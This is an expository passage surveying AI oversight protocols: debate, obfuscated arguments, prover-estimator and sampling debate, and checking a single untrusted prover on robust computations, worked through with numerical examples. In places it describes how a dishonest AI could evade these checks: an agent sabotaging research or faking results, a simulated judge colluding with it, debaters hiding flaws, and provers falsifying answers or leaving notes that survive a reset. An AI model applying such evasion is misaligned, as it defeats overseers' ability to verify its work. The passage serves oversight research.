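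In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could chat with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on factual questions, conversations that ended in a correct answer averaged 4.5 human turns, against 5.6 for those that did not. They suggest that people often answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy raises accuracy without anyone detecting an error, and it stops helping once the model can answer every question the person can.

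### How a safety case depends on this assumption

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The developer trains the agent through debate, and a model that simulates human judges decides who wins.

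"Good human input" is a key assumption in the sketch. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training, so they concentrate on systematic ones. Their argument requires limits on how often human judges are systematically wrong and on how often the simulated judge systematically differs from them.

Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates for the human judges in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics. But people who judge mathematics well may judge research plans badly. In fields without checkable answers, a developer could test for known biases, but this would miss unknown ones. Buhl and colleagues also do not know how low the systematic error needs to be.

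The simulated judge could deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the agent. It could also have biases that extra copies would not remove. On one benchmark, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of at least 0.94 between the errors of jurors that were all copies of a Qwen3 model. By the formula for correlated raters, even an unlimited number of such jurors is worth at most 1.06 independent ones. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with an induced false belief chose the right statement 13 per cent of the time before a debate and 8 per cent afterwards.

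The sketch also uses $\varepsilon$, but for the share of the *agent's* outputs that are wrong. This share can be much larger than the share of questions that people answer wrongly. If each output depends on 50 human judgements and 1 per cent of judgements are wrong in random places, about 40 per cent of outputs depend on at least one wrong judgement. Not every wrong judgement changes the output, but a dishonest agent would look for those that do.

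Buhl and colleagues cannot tell where the training signal fails, so they assume that each remaining error does the worst damage possible. They then argue that sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent's error rate allows. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions and sabotage requires 50 bad ones. An error rate of 0.1 per cent allows about 10 bad actions, which is too few for sabotage, but a rate of 1 per cent allows about 100. The safety argument therefore fails if systematic human error raises the agent's error rate from 0.1 to 1 per cent.

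To reduce the risk, the sketch limits the agent to technical research questions, where moral and emotional biases should matter less, though errors of reasoning are still expected. It also suggests letting debaters block questions that people are likely to get wrong. Irving's rewriting rule is one way to do this.

As a further safeguard, the company would debate each finished research paper $n$ times and use it only if it passed every time. If judges miss a false claim at random 10 per cent of the time, it passes three independent debates only once in a thousand attempts, but if they miss it because of a bias they all share, it can pass all three.

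## Arguments too large to search and too sensitive to trust

Doubly-efficient debate requires A to write out a full transcript. When the transcript is too long for that, the debaters can try recursion. A splits a claim into a few sub-claims and B picks a false one. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge. If every claim rests on ten others, the sixth level of the tree contains a million claims, but the debate visits only one claim per level.

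Recursion requires B to know which sub-claim is false. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports from experiments with human debaters that a dishonest A can often write an argument with a fatal flaw that neither side can find. It calls this the obfuscated arguments problem.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Fast tests show that it is not prime, but they don't reveal its factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. Suppose A falsely claims that the number is prime. A picks a number $X$ and offers two sub-claims: no prime factor is smaller than $X$, and no prime factor other than the number itself is larger. B knows that at least one of these is false, but not which. If B could always identify a false one, B could find a factor by halving the range about a thousand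 times.

A dishonest debater can also raise B's complaint against an honest argument. Suppose the honest side proves that the test is reliable in order to show that the number is not prime. The dishonest side can reply that some step of the proof must be wrong, without saying which. In both cases the judge hears one side defend a long argument and the other insist that it has a flaw somewhere. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

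Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate. The honest side could explain that mistakes in a proof are much easier to find than factors, so failing to find a mistake is stronger evidence that there is none. They were more worried by debates about physics questions, such as how a ball on a string moves. For every physics question they studied, they could construct a dishonest argument that they saw no way to tell from an honest one.

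In their recipe, a debater starts with an answer that may be wrong and picks a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater argues that the sub-claim is true and supports the answer, then repeats the procedure. After many rounds, a debater defending a wrong answer can rely on many false sub-claims without knowing which ones are false.

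The honest arguments about physics were also long, and a single error could overturn many of them. One tree had about 30 claims when less than half of it had been expanded. The largest disagreement at the ends of its branches was between probabilities of about 100 per cent and 96 per cent, so a judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure to favour the honest side. The experimenters did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws, so it's unclear how often the problem would arise between well-matched opponents.

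The proof that debate reaches PSPACE assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and the obfuscated arguments break this assumption. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, we can trust only conclusions in MA, where A could have written out the full argument anyway. Checking random parts of an argument still works when the argument is small, or when it is robust enough that the conclusion is right unless many steps are wrong. Later protocols build on this robustness.

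### Stating probabilities instead of naming the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) removes B's duty to find the flaw. A is the prover, who splits claims, and B is the estimator, who only says how probable they are. A also chooses which sub-claim to pursue, a choice that earlier protocols gave to the opponent. The debate runs as follows:

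1. A says whether the main claim is true, and B states a probability $p$ that it is.
2. A says whether $p$ is too low, too high or about right.
3. A splits the claim into $q$ sub-claims. An agreed rule, such as a majority vote, determines what their answers imply for the claim.
4. B gives a probability for every combination of answers to the sub-claims.
5. A random draw from B's probabilities picks one combination, and the rule turns it into a result $v$, which is 1 for true and 0 for false.
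6. A picks a sub-claim, and the debate returns to step 2 with B's probability for that sub-claim as the new $p$.

After $d$ splits, a person judges the remaining claim, and that answer replaces the random result.

The rounds count down from $d$ to 0. In round $k$ A receives

$$\rho^{-k}\, s\,(v-p),$$

where $s$ is $+1$ if A called $p$ too low, $-1$ if A called it too high, and 0 otherwise. The number $\rho$ is greater than 1, so the stakes grow by a factor of $\rho$ each round and are highest when the person answers. A also receives $\rho^{-(d+1)}$ at the start if a random draw with B's first probability agrees with A's answer. B loses whatever A gains.

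Suppose A splits a false claim into ten sub-claims. One of them is false, but neither debater knows which, so B says that each is 90 per cent likely to be true. If A picks one and says that 90 per cent is too low, A gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, which averages to zero. Saying that it is too high also averages to zero. A can expect to gain only by knowing something about the false sub-claim that B's probabilities don't reflect.

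In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) compare this to reviewing a program with all its logic in one giant function. The program is probably full of bugs, though neither the author nor the reviewer may know where they are. The reviewer can still sensibly estimate how likely bugs are.

The proof shows that B can always find such odds with a limited amount of computation. B starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability. If A can tell draws from B's probabilities apart from the true answers, on average over many questions, B adjusts its probabilities to remove the difference. B needs only a limited number of adjustments, and each one uses A's strategy, so B's work is a multiple of A's.

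Nobody could run this procedure, because each adjustment requires the true answers. The procedure shows that a good enough B exists, but training still has to find it. The multiple can also be enormous. In the corrected version of the paper, it includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of sub-claims, because B gives a probability for every combination of answers. This factor is 32,768 for five sub-claims and about $10^{89}$ for 99. The theorem is therefore useful only when each claim depends on only a few others.

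A and B must also be similar systems. Irving wrote, in reply to a comment on his post with Brown-Cohen, that if A is a much stronger or very different model, A may be able to locate a flaw that B cannot.

### Why an honest prover needs a stable argument

Letting B be uncertain creates a new problem, because a dishonest B can cast doubt on a good argument. Suppose A correctly claims that all 2,000 clauses of a contract are sound. B replies that exactly one clause is bad, so the contract is certainly unsound, and that every clause is equally likely to be the bad one. B therefore gives each clause a 99.95 per cent chance of being sound. These figures are consistent, and whichever clause A picks, B is wrong by only one part in 2,000. An honest B would give the same figures if A really had hidden one bad clause.

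The protocol therefore guarantees success for an honest A only if the argument is stable. Suppose the answers to the sub-claims are drawn from a probability distribution in which each answer is wrong with probability at most $\delta$. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every such distribution and every $\delta$, the rule gives the wrong result with probability at most $\rho\delta$. For the contract, $\delta = \frac{1}{2000}$ can make the result certain to be wrong, so $\rho$ is at least 2,000. This definition comes from the corrected version. The original definition also limited the error in each answer given the answers before it, so the errors could not all occur together.

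If the argument is stable, B loses more by lying than it gains. Suppose a true claim has $\rho = 4$ and one split. B says the claim is 80 per cent likely, which is 0.2 too low and saves B $0.2/16 = 0.0125$ on average in the opening payment. A says the figure is too low. If B then gives the true probabilities for the sub-claims, A gains $0.2/4 = 0.05$. If B instead keeps the sub-claims consistent with 80 per cent, B must be wrong by at least 0.05 about one of them, because the argument is stable. A picks that sub-claim and gains 0.05 when the person answers. The stakes rise as fast as B can shrink the error, so B gains nothing by spreading a lie over more levels.

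The theorem has two parts:

- **Completeness:** if there is a $\rho$-stable argument and A can answer every sub-claim in it, an honest A earns at least $\rho^{-(d+1)}$ on average against any B.
- **Soundness:** for every strategy of A, there is a B of limited size that holds A's average payoff below $c\,\rho^{-(d+1)} + \eta$. Here $c$ is the share of questions that A answers correctly, and B can make $\eta$ smaller by computing more.

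Only completeness requires stability. If A's argument is unstable, B can still stop A from benefiting from a false answer, but A may be unable to defend a true one. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore say that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe.

Barnes commented that she had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem. A judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might hide a flaw, but then also rejects honest arguments that look the same. She praised the formal work but wrote that the protocol does not solve the examples from 2020. The protocol's theorem supports this view, because it does not cover an honest debater whose argument depends on every step.

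### A guarantee about averages

Soundness concerns the average payoff over many questions. With $\rho = 4$ and three splits, a prover who is always right receives at least $\frac{1}{256}$ per question, while a good B can limit a prover who is wrong 5 per cent of the time to about 95 per cent of that. The difference is about 0.0002 per debate, although the payoff from a single debate can reach 1 in its last round. The average payoff gives a trainer a reason to prefer the more accurate prover, but the payoff from one debate about one contract is weak evidence about that contract.

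The result also concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader (here A) commits to a strategy and a follower (B) sees it and chooses the best response. The proof constructs B's strategy only after fixing A's, so a B that works well against one prover may fail against another. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* recommends updating B several times for each update of A, so that B can respond to A's latest strategy.

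Suppose A lacks a stable argument on 1 per cent of questions and cannot answer all the sub-claims on another 1 per cent. By the corrected proof, A then gets fewer than 5 per cent of questions wrong at an equilibrium. With $\rho = 4$ and three splits, training has to come within about 0.00004 of the equilibrium payoff. The theorem doesn't limit which questions A gets wrong, so they could be the ones where mistakes do the most harm.

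### Choosing sub-claims at random

Li and colleagues replace the betting with a simpler protocol whose guarantee holds for each individual question. A splits the claim into sub-claims and answers each one. Without needing to know which answers are wrong, B then either objects that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors, in which case A loses, or picks a sub-claim at random for the next round.

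Their example is a claim that we would accept if most of the correct, published papers in a field supported it. Each sub-claim says that a particular paper is correct and supports the claim. Suppose A says that two thirds of the papers do. If fewer than half really do, A has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers. B picks a paper at random from A's two thirds, and the sub-claim about it is false with probability at least $\frac{1}{6}\big/\frac{2}{3} = \frac{1}{4}$.

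If A says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single false sub-claim is enough to reverse the majority. If B checks one of those 50 papers at random, B finds the false sub-claim with probability $\frac{1}{50}$, so B would have to check all 50 to be sure.

Fractional block sensitivity extends this calculation to rules other than majority voting. Let $f$ be the agreed rule and $z$ the list of answers that A states. A set $S$ of sub-claims is sensitive if reversing the answers in $S$, and no others, changes the result of $f$. The fractional block sensitivity of $f$ at $z$ is the largest value of

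$$\sum_{S} w_S \quad\text{such that } w_S \ge 0 \text{ for every sensitive set } S, \text{ and } \sum_{S \ni i} w_S \le 1 \text{ for every sub-claim } i.$$

This is a linear program, meaning the total and the limits are both sums of the unknown weights $w_S$. Its solution is the largest total weight one can place on sets of errors that would reverse the conclusion, provided that the sets containing any one sub-claim have a total weight of at most 1.

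Suppose there are three sub-claims, A says that all are true, and $f$ is a majority vote. Changing any two answers to false reverses the result, so each of the three pairs is a sensitive set. If we give each pair a weight of $\frac{1}{2}$, every sub-claim carries a total of 1 because it belongs to two pairs. The three weights add up to 1.5, which is the maximum. If $f$ instead requires all three sub-claims to be true, each one is a sensitive set by itself and can have a weight of 1, so the total is 3.

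Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value. Here the dual is to find the smallest total weight, where each sub-claim $i$ has a weight $t_i \ge 0$ and the weights in every sensitive set add up to at least 1. B solves the dual and picks sub-claim $i$ with probability $t_i$ divided by the total weight.

If A's conclusion is false, reversing all of A's wrong answers would give the correct conclusion, so the wrong answers form a sensitive set. Their weights add up to at least 1, while all the weights together add up to at most $\rho$, the protocol's limit. B therefore picks a wrong answer with probability at least $1/\rho$, wherever A has placed the errors.

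For a majority of 99 papers, the solution gives equal weight to all the papers that A calls supportive and none to the rest:

| Papers A calls supportive | False sub-claims needed to reverse the result | $\rho$ | B's chance of picking a false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |

For the AND rule, where every sub-claim has to be true, $\rho$ equals the number of sub-claims.

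This number also measures stability in prover-estimator debate. If the estimator makes all the answers in a set $S$ wrong at once with probability $\delta w_S$, each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most $\delta$, and the conclusion is wrong with probability $\delta\sum w_S$. The largest possible value of $\sum w_S$ is the fractional block sensitivity. So the two protocols can handle exactly the same arguments, but the newer one doesn't require B to compute probabilities for $2^{99}$ combinations of answers. The dual may still have a constraint for each of a huge number of sensitive sets, so B needs a rule, such as majority voting, whose structure makes the program easy to solve.

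### The cost of going deeper

If each paper's correctness rests on another 99 sub-claims, the debate continues to a second level, then a third. At each level, B keeps a false claim with probability at least $1/\rho$. After $d$ levels, a person judges the remaining claim and finds it false with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$.

With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, B has at least a one in $4^3 = 64$ chance of exposing a lie in each debate. Exposing it with 99 per cent probability therefore takes 293 debates, each with one human judgement, while the complete tree has $99^3 = 970{,}299$ claims at the bottom. If 50 of the 99 claims at every level are supposedly true, the chance per debate falls to one in 125,000. Reaching 99 per cent probability then takes about 576,000 debates, whereas checking every supposedly true claim directly takes only 125,000 judgements.

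Li and colleagues give a general bound of $O(\rho^d \log n)$ debates, where $n$ is the length of the question. The factor of $\log n$ makes the chance of missing a lie shrink like a power of $1/n$. In the usual setting, the depth $d$ grows in proportion to $\log n$. If $d = \log_2 n$ and $\rho = 4$, the number of debates is about $n^2$, ignoring the $\log n$ factor, while the complete tree has about $n^{6.6}$ claims at the bottom.

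Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgement for the same tree, but the debaters would have to work through all 970,299 claims. The newer protocol uses more human judgements to reduce the debaters' work, with A answering 297 sub-claims per debate.

The calculation assumes that people answer without error. If a person wrongly rejects a true claim 1 per cent of the time, an honest A has only about a 5 per cent chance of winning all 293 debates. Asking five independent people each time and following the majority raises that chance to more than 99 per cent, but requires 1,465 judgements.

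### When honesty is the best strategy

A dominant strategy is one that a player can't improve on, whatever the opponent does. In this protocol, an honest A who has a suitable tree of sub-claims wins every debate, even against a hostile B. An honest B follows the same sampling method against every A. Unlike in prover-estimator debate, neither player has to adapt to the other. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

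B's task is also so simple that it hardly needs a second AI system. If the linear program is easy to solve, ordinary software can check the sensitivity and pick the sub-claims. A still has to make an argument that passes these checks, but nobody has to argue against it.

However, honesty is dominant only for questions with a low-sensitivity argument. Suppose that exactly 50 of 99 papers support a claim, and the protocol allows $\rho$ up to 4. If A reports this count truthfully, A loses immediately, although the claim is true. If A says that 66 papers support the claim, the conclusion is still right, but 16 of the 66 answers are wrong. B picks one of the wrong answers only 24 per cent of the time, and A may still win from there. The rule is meant to discourage fragile arguments, but it rewards A for exaggerating the evidence when the true majority is narrow. Repeating the debate makes the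 exaggeration harder to sustain but does not help an honest A.

### A lower bound on the search

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. They combine an honest B and the judge into a single checker, who sees the full tree, may question A at any length, and can ask the oracle $m$ questions. They assume that every split in the tree has fractional block sensitivity at least $\rho$ and that no two claims at the bottom depend on the same oracle question. Under these assumptions, some other oracle reverses the correct conclusion but changes the checker's chance of accepting by at most $m\rho^{-d}$.

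The proof extends the parity argument about a single falsified answer. If we draw one of the whole tree's sensitive sets at random, in proportion to the optimal weights, any given question belongs to that set with probability at most $\rho^{-d}$, so $m$ questions hit it with probability at most $m\rho^{-d}$. At least one fixed set must therefore be hit with probability no higher than this. Reversing the oracle's answers on that set reverses the correct conclusion, but the checker usually doesn't notice.

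A checker who is right with probability $\frac{2}{3}$ under both oracles must therefore ask at least $\rho^d/3$ questions. For 99 per cent reliability with $\rho^d = 64$, the checker must ask at least 63 questions, and the protocol uses 293.

The bound counts B's questions together with the judge's, so it does not contradict doubly-efficient debate, where the debaters predict almost all the answers themselves. It shows that people or debaters must examine about $\rho^d$ answers in total, and asking people less often cannot reduce that number.

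The bound also assumes that the oracle's answers could have been different. In the RSA-2048 example, A's tree of intervals is extremely sensitive, because only one or two of a vast number of intervals contain a factor. But arithmetic fixes the answers, and B can settle the question by running a primality test, which is easier than checking A's argument and doesn't require looking at any interval.

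### Whether progress requires opening the black box

Li and colleagues conclude from this bound that further progress requires relaxing the black-box assumption, though they doubt that the algebraic methods behind IP = PSPACE could help. They leave open whether some other relaxation might work, or whether B could use its ability to solve the same problems as A, perhaps by exploiting the limits on A's computing power.

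The conclusion holds for arguments whose bottom-level answers are unrelated to each other. But the theorem treats human judgement as a black box that B can learn about only by asking questions, and a protocol could go beyond this without any new access to people. A language model also has knowledge from its training, and may recognise a weak step as an experienced reviewer recognises suspicious code. If B can predict which of four branches contains the flaw, the debate no longer needs $4^d$ attempts.

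Barnes described a version of this idea in her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. The debaters in the RSA-2048 example understand enough mathematics to tell quickly whether a step in the proof of the primality test is correct, but they have no quick way to find a factor. She hopes for a protocol that can distinguish arguments whose structure matches the debaters' understanding from arguments where they would not know which branch contains a flaw. Judges could then trust some large, sensitive arguments. No current protocol can do this, and a debater's claim to understand an argument in this way is hard to verify.

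### Which real arguments are stable

Arguments from a large body of evidence are the best candidates. Researchers who combine many studies often repeat the analysis with each study left out in turn, to see whether any one determines the result. This test is weaker than it appears, because if a conclusion from 200 studies survives the loss of any single one, at least two must be wrong to overturn it, which guarantees only that $\rho$ is at most 100. To guarantee $\rho = 4$, the conclusion would have to survive errors in any 49 of the 200.

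At the other extreme, one invalid step can ruin a mathematical proof. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters write mathematical sub-claims as proofs that software can check, and debate only the claims that rest on noisy evidence. This seems sensible where the two kinds of claim separate cleanly. But the claim that a program has no security hole depends, like a proof, on every part of the program, and it often relies on assumptions about users and attackers that nobody can state as mathematics.

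Majority votes over independent pieces of evidence don't necessarily make such an argument stable. They do under the original definition of stability, because errors would rarely occur together, but the corrected definition allows errors to coincide. Suppose 101 pieces of evidence support each of the 2,000 clauses in a contract. A dishonest A can hide a bad clause by giving wrong answers about only 51 of that clause's pieces of evidence. Checking one of the 202,000 pieces at random has about a one in 4,000 chance of finding a wrong answer, so $\rho$ is about 4,000 instead of 2,000.

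A debater could also create redundancy artificially by rewriting a problem in terms of polynomials, as the algebraic proof systems do. Irving points out that this is why the theorem requires A to know the answers to the sub-claims. The rewritten problem has plenty of independent evidence, but A may be unable to answer its questions.

Some knowledge may have no stable argument that people can follow. Barnes repeats an example from Christiano, in which a model learns to translate a language without seeing any translations. The model may translate a sentence correctly because of patterns in millions of other sentences, with no short list of reasons that a person could check. Barnes thinks such cases may be rare, and she suspects that the honest debaters in the physics experiments could have built more stable arguments by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

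Researchers could test how often stable arguments exist. In the same discussion, Jacob Pfau proposed asking debaters whether a textbook uses a certain theorem to prove another, when only the debaters can see the textbook's proof. The dishonest side could offer a correct but unusual proof, so the honest side would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau found it unclear what independent evidence that one proof is more natural would look like.

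## Checking a single prover when the computation is robust

In the sampling protocol of Li and colleagues, the opponent has so little to do that ordinary software can often replace it. Chen and colleagues (ICML 2026) remove the opponent. Their judge questions a single untrusted prover and asks people about a small sample of the judgements the prover relied on.

They object that debate works only if both AI systems have the right incentives and equal abilities, and if one of them tells the truth. The last condition worries them most because it assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which may not be true in a given setting. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, add that oversight matters most when we don't know whether we can trust any AI model.

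Defenders of debate answer each point. A trainer can match the debaters' abilities by using two copies of one model, much as AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. The rules create the incentive, because one debater wins when the other loses. Training is supposed to produce truthfulness, because honesty is a dominant strategy in Li and colleagues' protocol whenever a low-sensitivity argument exists.

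These answers are only partly reassuring. Two copies of a model share its blind spots, and training may never reach the best strategy. Still, a method with a single prover has to make up for the missing opponent, and Chen and colleagues do this by restricting the computations the prover may prove.

### Why a few hundred random checks are enough

Suppose a computation depends on people's answers to 10,000 yes-or-no questions. The prover predicts all the answers, records them and states the output. The judge picks some of the questions at random and puts them to people. This check fails for computations in which one false answer can change the output, so Chen and colleagues require robustness. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change.

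If ε is 1 per cent, a prover must falsify more than 100 of the 10,000 answers to produce a false output. The chance that 300 random checks miss them all is at most $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 per cent. With 459 checks it falls below 1 per cent. These numbers depend only on ε, so a computation with ten million judgements needs no more checks than one with 10,000.

The judge rejects after a single mismatch, so an honest prover that predicts people imperfectly can fail. If 0.5 per cent of its predictions are wrong, the output is still correct, but the prover passes all 300 checks only about 22 per cent of the time. A judge could allow a few mismatches if ε were well above the prover's error rate. If ε is 10 per cent and the prover is wrong 1 per cent of the time, a judge who makes 300 checks and accepts up to 12 mismatches would almost never decide wrongly.

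The definition needs more care when later questions depend on earlier answers. Let $C$ be a circuit that puts $\ell$ questions to the oracle $O$ on input $x$. Replace the oracle's answers with a list $w$, and let $q_j(w)$ be the question that $C$ then asks at position $j$. Guan and colleagues call $C$ ε-robust at $x$ if every list $w$ satisfies

$$\left|\{j : w_j \neq O(q_j(w))\}\right| \le \varepsilon\ell \quad\Longrightarrow\quad C(x,w) = C^O(x).$$

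An answer counts as wrong only if it is wrong for the question actually asked. Suppose the first question in a review is whether English or Scottish law governs a contract, and the next 9,999 questions depend on the answer. A prover can answer the first question falsely and the rest truthfully. If that one false answer changes the verdict, the review is not robust to any useful degree.

### Which computations are robust

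Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and an output that a few mistakes can overturn doesn't mean much. Robustness also gives some protection against systematic error. If people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of the questions used in a computation, correcting those answers would not change its output. Here ε is a fraction of the questions in that computation, whereas in Irving's model of an attacker who rewrites answers, it is a fraction of all possible questions, so the rewritten answers may include every one that matters to a particular debate.

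They suggest that many tasks could be made robust through redundancy, by rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer from several people. Redundancy helps less with the contract. Even if 101 lawyers vote on each of the 2,000 clauses, 51 falsified answers are enough to hide an unsound clause. Finding one of those answers with 95 per cent probability takes about 11,900 random checks, roughly as many as asking six lawyers about every clause. Larger panels don't reduce the number of checks, because the total number of answers grows as fast as the number the prover must falsify.

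Some other questions are easier to make robust. Suppose a trainer wants to know whether most of 10,000 answers are yes. The trainer can ask for proof of a stricter claim, that at least 5,101 are yes. If no more than 5,000 are yes, the prover must then falsify at least 101 answers. But an honest prover cannot establish a majority this way when only 5,001 to 5,100 answers are yes.

Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, require robustness only where the claim is false. This works because the verifier needs protection only from false claims. Guan and colleagues require robustness only on the input under discussion. Chen and colleagues require it on every input of a given length, which rules out an ordinary majority vote, since some inputs produce a nearly even split.

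### Whether the prover asked the right questions

Random checks confirm that the recorded answers are right, but the prover could have replaced the required questions with 10,000 easy ones and answered those truthfully. In a contract review, the judge can look up what question 5,312 should have been, but in the review of research on caffeine and learning, that question might depend on a long literature search, which the judge would have to repeat. The judge also has to know that the stated output follows from the answers.

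Once the answers are written down as data, however, both of these are ordinary computations with readable code, so the algebraic proof methods that fail for oracles work again. Chen and colleagues use an existing tool called an interactive proof of proximity. It lets a judge test whether a long string has some property while reading only a few positions in it, but the test only has to reject strings that are far from having the property.

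Here the string is the true record of questions and answers, and the property is that the computation outputs 1 when it receives those answers. If no question depends on an earlier answer, the protocol runs as follows:

1. The prover and the judge carry out the proximity proof. At the end, the judge knows which positions of the record to read, about $1/\varepsilon$ of them.
2. The prover states the question and answer at each of those positions.
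3. The judge puts the questions to people and compares the answers.
4. The prover gives an ordinary interactive proof that these are the questions the instructions produce.

Suppose the true output is 0. By robustness, any record that leads to 1 differs from the true record in more than a fraction ε of its entries. So if the prover reports the true entries in step 2, the proximity proof will almost certainly fail. If the prover reports anything else, it will almost certainly fail step 3 or step 4.

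### When later questions depend on earlier answers

In the caffeine review, the instructions might call for people to judge first whether each study has a clear flaw, and then whether the remaining studies measured comparable outcomes. The prover can no longer prove in step 4 that a second-level question is right, because it depends on human answers from the first level.

A second proximity proof, about the first-level answers, would not solve this problem, because it only guarantees that *some* record close to the true one leads to the stated question. Even if the final output is robust, changing a single answer about one study can change the next question. The prover could therefore wait to hear which second-level question the judge wants, then choose a slightly altered first-level record to suit it.

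To prevent this, the prover sends a checksum of each level's record at the start. A checksum is a short summary that differs between any two records that are both close to the true one. Suppose the true answers about four studies are yes, no, yes, yes, and the prover can get away with changing one. The checksum could consist of the number of yeses and the sum of their positions:

| Record | Yeses | Sum of positions |
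|---|---|---|
| yes, no, yes, yes (true) | 3 | 8 |
| **no**, no, yes, yes | 2 | 7 |
| yes, no, **no**, yes | 2 | 5 |

The two altered records have the same number of yeses, but the sum of positions distinguishes them. The prover can still alter an answer, but must then keep to one altered record. The protocol divides ε among the levels so that the alterations together stay within what the computation tolerates.

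Chen and colleagues' checksums use the same kind of algebra as the error-correcting codes on compact discs. A checksum that allows for 100 changed entries needs 200 numbers, so the checksum grows with the size of the computation if ε stays fixed.

### Fixing the record with cryptography

A hash function turns any text into a short value, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same value. The prover can hash every entry of the record, hash the results in pairs, and continue until one value, the root, is left. The root fixes the whole record exactly, so the judge no longer has to work through it level by level. To reveal one of 10,000 entries, the prover sends it with 14 intermediate values, and the judge recomputes the root.

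In Chen and colleagues' version, the prover first sends the root. It then uses a method Kilian published in 1992 to convince the judge that it knows a record with this root, and that the computation asks the recorded questions and outputs 1. Finally, the judge checks $2/\varepsilon$ random entries with people. For ε = 1 per cent, this takes 200 human judgements, which miss all the falsified answers at most 13 per cent of the time.

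Chen and colleagues compare their protocols by the number of judgements, the number of rounds of conversation, and the provers they withstand. Let $d$ be the number of levels of questions and $D$ the length of the longest chain of gates in the circuit. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the results for robust computations are:

| Protocol | Human judgements | Rounds | Secure against |
|---|---|---|---|
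| One level of questions | $1/\varepsilon$ | $D$ | any prover |
| Several levels, with checksums | $d/\varepsilon$ | $dD$ | any prover |
| Several levels, with hashing | $1/\varepsilon$ | constant | provers limited to polynomial time |

The two protocols that withstand any prover also require more work from the judge's software, whose running time includes a term proportional to $\varepsilon\ell D$ and so grows with the number of questions $\ell$. The trainer can reduce this term by choosing a smaller $\varepsilon$, since a computation that tolerates 1 per cent of wrong answers also tolerates 0.1 per cent. But reducing $\varepsilon$ from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent means that people have to check ten times as many answers.

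### Restoring the prover to a saved state

Guan and colleagues found a way to keep the prover from changing its record that takes less work. A judge who controls the computer the prover runs on can save the prover's state once it has worked out its record. The judge asks for one entry, restores the saved state and asks for another. The prover has no memory of the earlier question, so it cannot adapt its answers. Cross-examination applies the same idea to copies of a debater.

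The protocol needs about $1/\varepsilon$ human judgements and no cryptography, and it withstands provers with unlimited computing power. The honest prover's running time grows only in proportion to the size of the computation. The guarantee fails if the prover can leave notes somewhere the judge doesn't reset, which is a serious restriction when the prover is an AI agent with access to files or the internet.

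They tested the protocol with an image classifier as the oracle. The classifier guesses a handwritten digit from six visible pixels, and is right for 59.4 per cent of random pixel selections. Each computation collects the classifier's guesses for many selections from one image and outputs whether a majority favour a given digit. As the number of guesses rose from 256 to about 67 million, the median number of guesses the judge had to check stayed between 74 and 80. The chance of accepting a false claim was below one in a trillion.

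The experiment shows that the number of queries does stay flat, but the task hardly needs a prover. Guan and colleagues selected images for which the computation was robust, and the median ε was about 30 per cent. With that margin, at least 80 per cent of the guesses favour the right digit and at most 20 per cent favour any other. Without a prover, a judge could poll 125 random selections, follow the majority, and be just as reliable. A prover is more useful when the questions take a lot of work to answer or the output is harder to estimate than a simple share. Guan and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, not a realistic test of oversight.

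### Proofs without a conversation

Goldwasser and Kalai replace the conversation with one short proof for robust computations that use limited memory. The judge checks the proof with a secret key that hides which answers people will review, since a prover who knew this could falsify the others. Goldwasser and Kalai also prove that a fixed public checking procedure cannot work in general if it uses few oracle queries and public parameters much shorter than the input. This holds even for a simple majority vote.

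They also show that the computation need not be robust if the oracle digitally signs every answer. The prover then cannot falsify any answer, and anyone can check the proof without consulting the oracle. This suits a database, which can easily sign millions of answers. But if the oracle is a group of lawyers, the signatures save only the judge's time, because the lawyers must still answer all 10,000 questions before the answers can be signed.

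### Oracles that are low-degree polynomials

Chen and colleagues' other approach places no condition on the computation, but it makes the strong assumption that the oracle's answers are the values of a low-degree polynomial, which the judge can query at any point. Under this assumption, the judge needs only one query.

Suppose the oracle is $O(z) = z^2$, with all arithmetic modulo 101, and a computation queries it at 3 and then 5. The prover encodes the queries in the polynomial $G(t) = 2t+1$, which gives 3 at $t=1$ and 5 at $t=2$. The polynomial $F(t) = O(G(t)) = (2t+1)^2$ gives the true answers, 9 and 25, at the same points. The prover commits to both polynomials and proves that the computation outputs 1 if it receives the answers encoded in $F$.

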